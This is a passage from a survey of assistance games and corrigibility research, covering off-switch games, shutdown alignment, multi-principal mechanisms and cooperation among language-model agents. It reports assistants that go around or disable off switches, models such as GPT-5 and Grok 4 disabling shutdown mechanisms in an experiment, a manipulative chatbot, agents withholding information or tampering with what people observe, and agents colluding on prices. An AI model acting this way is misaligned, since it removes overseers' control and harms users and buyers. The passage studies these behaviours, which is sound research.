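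This advantage depends on the assistant's model. Suppose a helper thinks a person wants either as much salt as possible or as little as possible, and the person orders a medium amount. Neither preference would make that the best choice, so the helper disobeys the first order. Milli and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with ten actions and sometimes ten or more features that might matter to the person. Assistants whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too often and could earn less reward than blindly obedient ones. Assistants whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed blindly obedient ones.

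One proposed remedy is for the assistant to estimate the reward parameters that make the person's past orders most likely. An assistant that does this will obey a first order whenever some reward it can represent would justify it. It will also take the same actions however rational it assumes the person to be, because changing the rationality parameter β only rescales the estimated reward. The theoretically optimal Bayesian assistant has neither property.

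Milli and colleagues used the first property to detect missing features. Their assistant obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one based on that order alone. If it often would not have, its model probably leaves something out, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this prevented much of the loss from missing features and caused almost no loss when the model was right. The test relies on people giving orders that the model cannot explain, so it could miss an error that makes the person's orders look reasonable for the wrong reasons. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for assistants that can judge when to obey, but err on the side of obedience until the models are better.

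### A belief with no bad outcome

The assistant in the original example was uncertain, but its prior included the right possibilities. Suppose its designers mistakenly gave it a prior in which the plan is worth +50 with probability 0.6 and +10 with probability 0.4. The assistant is still uncertain, but both values it considers possible are positive. It values acting at 34 and deferring at 34(1 − e), so it has no reason to prefer deferring and will act if it expects the person to make any mistakes.

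If the second outcome is really −40, the assistant gets 14 on average when it could have had 30 − 46e. Pressing the switch leaves its belief at 0.6 and 0.4, because in its model only a mistake can explain the press, and mistakes are equally likely in both cases. The person presses the switch to report that the plan is bad, but the assistant's prior gives that possibility zero probability.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) demonstrates the problem with a programming error. A risky path is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth either 2 or −50. A safe path is worth 1. In 10% of cases, the programmers make a sign error and the assistant uses 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty assistant then expects at least 2 from the risky path and takes it, whatever the person says. In half of these cases the pair loses 50. These losses reduce the game's average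 value by 2.5, which is more than the pair could gain even if everything else went perfectly.

An off switch on the risky path doesn't help if the assistant decides whether to obey it, because the assistant still expects to gain by continuing. Carey also tried a switch that stops the assistant automatically. With this switch, the person orders the safe path and then orders a shutdown if the assistant takes the risky one. This strategy yields 1 when the program is correct and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

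But if the faulty assistant can go around the place where the switch works, it will, because it expects the person to press the switch by mistake now and then. A large reward for shutting down fixes this, but then even a correct assistant shuts down without doing its job. Utility indifference instead gives the assistant a reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down. In Carey's version, the assistant went around the switch whenever doing so offered even a tiny gain.

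Carey uses a sign error for simplicity and notes that a wrong prior has the same effect. A wrong assumption about whether the person is signalling could also have this effect. He recommends making shutdown depend on one small piece of code that engineers can check thoroughly, rather than on the entire prior and reward function being right. A designer could instead give the assistant a prior broad enough to cover everything that might matter, but Carey objects that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so any practical system will rely on approximations that may contain errors.

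### Learning until there is nothing left to ask

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that uncertainty doesn't give the assistant a lasting reason to defer, even if its prior is sound and it keeps learning. People hope the assistant will let them switch it off because they know more about its goal than it does, but it may do better by observing them until it has learned all it can and then pursuing the goal without them.

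An assistant that expects to reach this point also has a reason to avoid being switched off before then. Suppose the assistant in the example could disable the switch, study the person until it knew what the plan was worth, and then decide. This would be worth 30, compared with 30 − 46e for deferring, so any chance of human error would make disabling the switch the better option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their paper, which assumes that the person's decision is the assistant's only source of information.

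People who make this objection want an off switch that works when the assistant is wrong about what the person wants. A common reply is that an assistant that has correctly learned everything the person wants no longer needs correction. It will stop whenever the person wants it to, and a drunk or a small child will not be able to stop it by accident. This reply is sound if the assistant has learned correctly, but it doesn't address the case where it hasn't.

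Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute to Russell's group at Berkeley. It gives the example of an AI that is about to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. More observation would settle the colour without leading the AI to reconsider the paperclips. The objection is therefore most serious in combination with Carey's, because learning removes the uncertainty that the designers built in, and a wrong prior prevents the assistant from discovering what they left out.

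The person may also know something about the world that the assistant doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even an assistant that knew the person's preferences exactly could choose a plan the person knew to be disastrous. The assistant would therefore still have a reason to defer if it had learned only the person's preferences.

### When CIRL accepts shutdown

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues described what they wanted from a correctable, or corrigible, system. It should let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably help them do so. It should not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new systems it creates should be correctable too.

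Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turned much of this description into a definition. They call an assistant shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. It shuts down whenever the person asks. It ensures that the person will ask if, as far as the person can tell, continuing would be worse than stopping. And shutting it down does no harm on average, so it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable. They proved that the result of using such an assistant is, on average, at least as good for the person as a neutral outcome worth 0.

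CIRL aims at something different, which they call shutdown alignment. A shutdown-aligned assistant stops whenever it should, whether or not the person tells it to. They proved that CIRL achieves this under four conditions:

- By the time the assistant decides whether to stop, it knows the person's values.
- Its decision determines whether it really shuts down.
- The person never asks it to stop when continuing would be better.
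- It knows everything the person has observed.

A shutdown-aligned assistant also follows the person's requests if further conditions hold. Whenever the person asks it to stop, or might fail to ask when they should, the assistant must consider it possible that stopping is better. It must not always shut down, and shutting down must do no harm on average. In the example, these conditions rule out a person who ever stops the +50 plan by mistake. Carey and Everitt conclude that the conditions hold only in restricted circumstances.

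Their example of a chatbot that can influence whether its user asks it to stop illustrates the difference between alignment and control. Under one policy, the chatbot doesn't influence the user's decision and obeys it. Under another, it manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. If the manipulative chatbot knows the user's values, it stops at the right times, so it is shutdown-aligned, but the user has no control over it. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative policy would be worth −1 to them, less than the 0 they would get from shutting the chatbot down.

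Carey and Everitt also propose choosing the highest-reward policy among those that are shutdown instructable. This is hard to apply because two of the conditions for shutdown instructability refer to what is truly good for the person, and a designer who could specify that would have little need for an assistant that accepts correction.

### Putting deference above the task

A designer can make deference a goal in itself, in case the reasons to defer that come from the task disappear. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the assistant five goals in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The goals' weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait for approval.

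In a version with only two goals, waiting and doing the task, waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1. Task rewards in the example lie between −50 and 50, so two actions can differ by at most 100 on the task. Any weight above 50 on the score for waiting creates a larger difference than that, so the assistant always waits. With a weight of 60 and a person who errs half the time, waiting scores 60 + 7 = 67 and acting scores −60 + 14 = −46. The assistant waits, even though this lowers its expected task reward by 7 points.

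The assistant also waits when its prior contains no bad outcome, which is the main advantage over plain CIRL. Even if it is certain that the plan is good, that certainty affects only the task score. Nayebi proved that in a single round the full version always waits when it can, regardless of what the two players know or how often the person errs. Over several rounds, the theorem limits the probability of a violation if the assistant has learned the five goals with only small errors. Agents it creates have to inherit the same goals.

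Deferring to a person can still lead to a bad outcome. If the person errs 80% of the time, deferring is worth 30 − 46 × 0.8 = −6.8. Nayebi proved more generally that a corrigible assistant can be harmful and a beneficial one can be incorrigible. To show that his design benefits people, he has to assume that they stop the assistant whenever they expect its plan to do harm. The design also asks for permission whenever it can, which is a serious problem if the person's attention is scarce.

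The remaining difficulty is measuring the goals. A system has to recognise whether its off switch still works and whether a statement is true. Nayebi suggests signals that developers could use with language models today, but notes that the ones for honesty and side effects work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens and still need extending to agents that work for hours. He also proved that no procedure can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

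*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reaches a similar design from a result by Thornley. An agent with a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press, and an agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. The paper proposes making the preference depend on the instruction, so that the agent prefers to shut down if told to and to continue otherwise, and giving this preference absolute priority over the task.

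The same paper describes an experiment in which language models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over user messages. The result doesn't test the off-switch theorem, because nobody had trained these models to solve an assistance game, but it does show that stating a priority in words may not be enough to make a model follow it.

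### When the two see different things

So far the person has known everything relevant to the decision. An assistant that reads thousands of files or runs its own tests will often know things the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared reward and the perfectly rational person but lets each player see only part of the situation.

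In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
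| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should approve only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair can raise the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. This is the best the two can do without talking, so the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the person never makes mistakes.

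The person also learns something from the assistant's question here, because the assistant asks only about new code. A person with version 1.0 therefore knows to refuse. If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer.

Garber and colleagues proved the general version of this. If the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or the assistant can tell them all of it, some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always defer. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the person slightly more information or letting the assistant send a few more messages can make the assistant defer less rather than more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always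 asks first if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When the person can see the whole number, the pair's average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the best assistant now runs one type of code without asking.

More information never hurts a pair that plays optimally, but it can hurt if the person ignores what the assistant's question implies. The assistant may then have a reason to withhold information from the person. Garber and colleagues compare this with a 2024 result by Scott Emmons and others, who found that in assistance games where neither player sees everything, the assistant's best policy can involve tampering with what the person observes. A shared reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the assistant will be open with the person, though if the assistant can tell the person everything it knows, it no longer has this reason to act alone.

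### People without a complete reward function

The off-switch game assumes that every plan has a definite value to the person. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) rejects this premise and names assistance games as one of the approaches that rely on it. It follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no single θ exists for the machine to learn, and assuming one already takes a position on what values are like.

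Finding two options incomparable is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose someone can't decide between a job near their family and a more interesting one far away. If they were indifferent, an extra €100 a year for either job would decide it. If they find the jobs incomparable, the €100 won't decide it, even though they would prefer either job with the extra money to the same job without it.

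*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that someone who has to choose between incomparable options will appear irrational to an assistant, because they may choose differently each time. Developers cause this problem when they ask people to pick the better of two answers without letting them say they can't compare the two. These reversals could also weaken the assistant's deference. If it took them for mistakes and concluded that the person errs half the time, it would put the value of deferring in the original example at 7 and act on its own.

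The paper's remedy is to allow incomplete preferences. One way to represent them is with several reward functions, where the person prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree. Suppose the plan is worth +50 by one of the person's values and −40 by another. An assistant that treated these as guesses about a single θ, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, would average them to 14 and might go ahead. An assistant that accepted both would have no basis for preferring to carry out the plan or to drop it, and could leave the choice to the person. Further learning would not remove this reason to ask, though it can remove one that comes only from uncertainty.

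Spizzirri replies that incomplete preferences only postpone the problem. The assistant still has to act, so it must weight the values after all, pick arbitrarily or ask a person every time, and he considers asking every time impractical on a large scale. The objection is fair for an assistant that has to act alone, but weaker when the person is available and the choice is important enough to ask about, since people arguably want to make such choices themselves.

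### Keeping options open

An assistant might also help without estimating any reward, by preserving the person's ability to get whatever they turn out to want. One measure of this ability is empowerment, the largest amount of information a person's actions can carry about the resulting state. If the outcome of each action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about. For example, if we count only finished meals as states, someone who can make either a sandwich or a soup has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment, and someone who can make only one of them has 0.

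In the kitchen, a helper that maximised this number could begin by fetching the meat, which belongs in both meals. It would need no belief about the recipe or model of how the person's behaviour reveals it, so a wrong prior over recipes or a wrong β could not mislead it. But once one portion each of bread and meat is on the counter, any further ingredient rules out at least one meal, so the helper would stop even if the person had just asked for soup. Finishing almost any task closes off some alternatives, and empowerment weights options the person wants the same as options they would never choose.

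Carey and Everitt discuss a related test called non-obstruction. An assistant passes if, for each goal on a list of goals the person might have, it leaves them at least as well off as if it had shut down. The assistant may finish the soup, provided that it would have behaved differently for someone who wanted a sandwich. Carey and Everitt proved that an assistant passes the test for every change of mind that leaves the person equally watchful exactly when it obeys shutdown requests and makes sure the person knows when to make them.

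Another method, attainable utility preservation, penalises actions that change how well the assistant could achieve a range of other goals. Nayebi uses it to discourage irreversible effects, and ranks avoiding them above completing the task. The designer has to choose the other goals, but doesn't need to know which of them the person has. If none of these goals depends on the tomatoes, the assistant can use up all the tomatoes without penalty.

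## Several people, several agents and partly conflicting interests

An assistance game has one human, and the assistant shares that human's reward. But a recommendation system serves many people who want different things, and an AI agent that negotiates a price may face an agent working for the seller. When interests partly conflict, people have reasons to mislead an assistant. Agents that each serve their own user well can also produce an outcome that every user dislikes.

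### One assistant and several people

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to one assistant that acts for several people. Each person tries to maximise a private reward function. The assistant tries to maximise some combination of their rewards, such as the sum or the reward of the worst-off person.

Suppose the kitchen helper will cook one meal for two people, Ana and Ben, and aims for the largest total reward. The values below come from a second paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020):

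| | Sandwich | Soup | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If both report these values honestly, the helper makes soup and each gets 0.4. Suppose reports have to add up to 1, so that nobody can win by claiming that lunch matters a million times more to them. Ana can still report 1 for the sandwich and 0 for everything else. The reported totals are then 1, 0.4 and 0.6, and the helper makes her a sandwich. She doesn't even need to exaggerate that much, since 0.71 for the sandwich and 0.29 for the soup would be enough. If Ben exaggerates too, the sandwich and the salad tie, and the helper tosses a coin. Their rewards, with Ana's first, are:

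| | Ben is honest | Ben exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is honest | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.6 |
| Ana exaggerates | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Each of them does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had been honest.

A cleverer rule for combining the reports won't fully solve this. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a rule doesn't use chance, allows three or more outcomes, and gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then one person dictates the outcome. In 1978 he showed that, apart from technical conditions, a rule that uses chance and gives everyone such a strategy has to be a random mixture of rules that allow only two outcomes and rules that let one person choose. For example, the helper could toss a coin to decide whether Ana or Ben picks the meal. Neither would have a reason to lie, but they would never get soup, and each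 would average 0.3, the same as when both exaggerate.

People still have an incentive to mislead an assistant that learns from their behaviour instead of their reports. If the assistant fits a single reward function to everyone's demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL, its behaviour will match the average demonstration. Say Ana likes four pinches of salt in the soup and Ben likes two. If both cook honestly, the assistant will use three, but Ana can get her four by demonstrating six, since six and two average to four. Fickinger and colleagues computed such demonstrations in a small simulated grid. One person did best by being honest when the other person's wants overlapped with theirs, and by misleading the assistant when the other person wanted something the first didn't care about.

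### Making people live with their demonstrations

Ana, however, has to eat the soup she demonstrates. The proposed way round Gibbard's theorem is to learn from choices that matter to the people who make them, which Fickinger and colleagues call a collegial mechanism. Each person then maximises

w × (reward from their own demonstration) + (reward from what the assistant does)

where w is how much the demonstration matters to them. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, people have no reason to mislead the assistant once w is above M. A misleading demonstration loses them at least w, and the assistant can give them at most M in return. For other rewards, the threshold is M divided by the smallest gap between a person's best option and the next best. Ana's gap is 0.2 and her highest reward is 0.6, so the meals she cooks herself would have to count more than three times as much as the helper's.

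Smaller weights also help. In a vote between three options with three voters, a third of possible preferences give a voter a reason to vote dishonestly. If the vote itself matters to the voter as much as the result does, the share falls to a ninth. But in the paper's grid experiment, the strategic person became honest only when w was above about 100.

Weights that large are hard to reach with a capable assistant, whose actions matter more than the user's. In the paperclip game, the person made two items and the assistant made 90. The mechanism works better for an assistant that watches people at work than for one that learns from anonymous messages. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day, and they would have been more careful if it had learned from their work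 accounts.

Honest demonstrations are also not enough for the assistant to find the best outcome. Ana picks a sandwich and Ben picks a salad, so the assistant never learns that soup is a good compromise. A single person who reliably picks their favourite gives the assistant all the information it needs, but with several such people it may keep choosing badly forever.

Another mechanism is meant to reveal people's full rankings. The people take turns choosing, and the assistant grants each person an option only the first time they pick it. Since people prefer rewards sooner, they work down their lists from the top. Options picked early are more likely to become the final choice. With K options, the best possible total is at most roughly √(K log K) times the mechanism's average total. This guarantee is useful when K is large, but with Ana and Ben's three meals, the mechanism averages a total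 of 0.66, about the same as choosing a meal at random.

### Why independent learners defect

Ana and Ben are in a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if they all do. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use this version:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
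|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) contrasts such games with the stag hunt, in which cooperation gives the best result but is only worthwhile if the others cooperate too. The obstacle to cooperation in the stag hunt is mistrust, rather than the temptation to defect that players face in the prisoner's dilemma.

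Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. Agent 1's average reward is 2q − p − 2. An independent learner treats q as a fixed part of the environment, so it can always raise its reward by lowering p. Agent 2 does the same with q, and both end up with −2 instead of the −1 they would each get if both cooperated.

If the agents play repeatedly, they can reward and punish each other. Under tit-for-tat, an agent cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if they care enough about the future, and they each earn −1 per round. But independent learners that start with random policies usually learn to defect, because early in training the partner hardly responds to what the agent does, so cooperation goes unrewarded.

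### Learning that anticipates learning

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, takes into account that the partner is learning too. Write x and y for the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for their returns. At each update, agent 1 does the following:

1. It predicts the partner's next learning step, which is η × ∂V₂/∂y for an independent learner with step size η.
2. It estimates its own return after that step, V₁(x, y + η × ∂V₂/∂y).
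3. It changes x in the direction that raises this estimate, allowing for the effect of x on the partner's step.

The change in x is then proportional to

∂V₁/∂x + η × ∂V₁/∂y × ∂²V₂/∂x∂y

The first term is what an independent learner would use. The second multiplies how much the partner's policy affects agent 1 by how much agent 1 can influence the direction of the partner's learning.

A simplified case shows the difference. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability x if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Agent 2 cooperates with probability y in every round. Ignoring discounting, their average rewards are

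V₁ = 2y − xy − 2 and V₂ = 2xy − y − 2

Agent 2's slope is 2x − 1, so it learns to cooperate more if agent 1 returns the favour more than half the time. An independent agent 1 follows only its own slope, −y, and learns to return favours less often. LOLA adds η × (2 − x) × 2 to that slope. With x and y at ½ and η = 1, the total is −0.5 + 3 = 2.5, so agent 1 learns to return favours more often, and agent 2 then learns to cooperate more.

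In the full repeated game, the average rewards per round were:

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, independent | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA, independent | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA, LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Either agent therefore gains by switching to LOLA, whatever the other uses. An agent that modelled its partner as a LOLA learner did no better against a LOLA agent than plain LOLA did. LOLA also worked in a game where two agents collect red and blue coins. Any coin is worth 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2 points. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. This share fell to about 60% when the LOLA agents had to estimate their partner's policy from its behaviour.

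When both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) describes this as arrogance, because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. *LOQA* (2024) reviews several methods that fix this and other weaknesses. Shaping a partner's learning doesn't necessarily benefit the partner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents steered other learners towards mutual benefit in some games and exploited them in others.

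For large models LOLA is also too expensive, because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, therefore used a successor called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than expected. The method replaces agent 1's advantage A₁ with

A₁ + c × A₂ × (discounted sum of agent 1's earlier advantages)

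where c sets the strength of the second term. If the game has been going well for agent 1, it learns to favour actions that help agent 2. If it has been going badly, it learns to favour actions that hurt agent 2.

Piche and colleagues first trained several open language models with ordinary reinforcement learning on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. The models started out fairly cooperative but became greedy in all three games. Greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that cooperated too readily. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned more together and resisted exploitation. But each agent's training updates required the other agent's advantages, which competing companies may be unwilling to share.

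### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs and then reveal their orders at the same time. Only one player can win outright, but almost nobody gets far without allies. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if their orders match.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data, on versions of the game that allow no messages. In a two-player version, DORA won 87% of the available points against top human players. In the seven-player game, where equal players would average 14.3%, one DORA scored 11% against six copies of an agent trained on human games, while one copy of that agent scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. DORA had learned to play well among other DORAs, and even that depended on the training run, since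 an agent from one run scored between 3% and 8% against six from another.

The remedy was to keep self-play close to human play, using piKL, the method Laidlaw and colleagues later used for their simulated builder. A player maximises its expected reward minus λ times a measure of how far its policy departs from an imitation of people. The resulting probability of action a is proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

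where τ(a) is the probability that the imitator would choose a, and Q(a) is the action's expected reward. Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, but B is worth 1 more. With λ = 1, the policy chooses B 23% of the time. With λ = 0.25, it chooses B 86% of the time.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared the approaches in 200 games with 62 people. DORA had an average score of 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games. The best agent trained with the new method averaged 27% and ranked first, although the margins of error were too wide to show that it was better than the best people.

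In 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, introduced CICERO, an agent that also converses with the other players. It predicts what each player will do from the board and the messages so far, then plans its own move. A language model trained on human games writes messages to fit the planned moves, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical or would give away too much. In 40 online games, CICERO's average score was 25.8%, more than twice the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents, who had not been told that they were playing with an AI agent.

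The evidence that self-play alone fails comes from the games without messages. Language should make the problem worse, because nothing in self-play steers the code that agents invent toward English. An agent can also play well with people without serving their interests. CICERO was largely honest and helpful to its partners, but as a means of winning, and because the scores in each game add up to 100%, its gains came at the other players' expense.

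### Language-model agents in social dilemmas

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds, with prompts that gave them no goal. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven share one pool, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each one it contributes. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other.

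Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 and the reasoning model o1-mini only 5.4. The researchers conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring more cooperation and may reduce it. But in their results, o3-mini's contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 at higher reasoning settings, which complicates the second point.

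Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, instead told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, and then changed the rules in ways that can make cooperation pay. In one, players could delegate their move to a mediator, which might cooperate only if everyone delegated. In another, they could agree on contracts. For example, if a defector in the table above has to pay the other player 2, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. In the results, 0% stands for the average payoff when everyone defects and 100% for the payoff when everyone cooperates:

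| Rules | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no changes | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their records | 32% | |
| New partners, with their records and their past partners' records | 23% | |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The last column simulates a population in which models that earn more become more common. Without new rules, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With a mediator, contracts or repeated play, selection favoured cooperation.

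Other tests give conflicting results on how cooperative models are. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found that cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when shown one past round and 25% when shown 80, while Gemma-3-12B always cooperated.

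A low cooperation score can reflect incompetence rather than selfishness. In one game in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), cooperating was each player's best move whatever the other did, yet non-reasoning models cooperated only about 60% of the time. Incompetence doesn't explain every failure to cooperate, though. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help each other without losing anything, but o3 still withheld information and often wrote about "leverage" in its private reasoning.

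### Whether aligning each agent is enough

Suppose two assistants have each solved an assistance game with their own user. Each knows exactly what its user wants and would stop if asked. If the users face the prisoner's dilemma above and care only about their own rewards, both assistants should defect in a single round, and both users get −2. Researchers in cooperative AI, a field that studies how AI agents with different goals can achieve good joint outcomes, make this their central argument: aligning each agent with its own user does not guarantee a good outcome for the users together. Piche and colleagues point to automated crawlers that collected training data so aggressively that they took small code-hosting sites offline, which could happen without any operator intending it.

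Tewolde and colleagues argue that training every model to be kinder relies on every developer and user choosing to do it, and that competition can drive out the kinder agents, as it did GPT-4o in their simulation.

The argument assumes that users are selfish. If each user values the other's reward at λ times their own, agent 1's cooperation changes the value of the outcome to its user by −1 + 2λ. This is positive when λ > ½, so cooperating is then best and the dilemma disappears. Real users may also care about the law and their reputation, and an assistant that understood them would take this into account. On this view, the remaining conflicts are the ones people already have, and people manage many of them with contracts, courts and repeated dealings. The results with contracts and mediators support this, since even models told to be selfish used them well. Some evidence also suggests that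 language models are not unusually selfish to begin with. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which three models were at least as cooperative as typical human players.

But someone has to enforce contracts, and agents on the internet will often deal with strangers, the situation in which the models in *CoopEval* did worst. Tewolde and colleagues also proved that each of their rule changes except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation in a demanding kind of equilibrium. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the agents have to coordinate on the cooperative one.

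Cooperation between agents can harm others. If two sellers' agents end a price war by keeping prices high, they solve their own dilemma at the buyers' expense.
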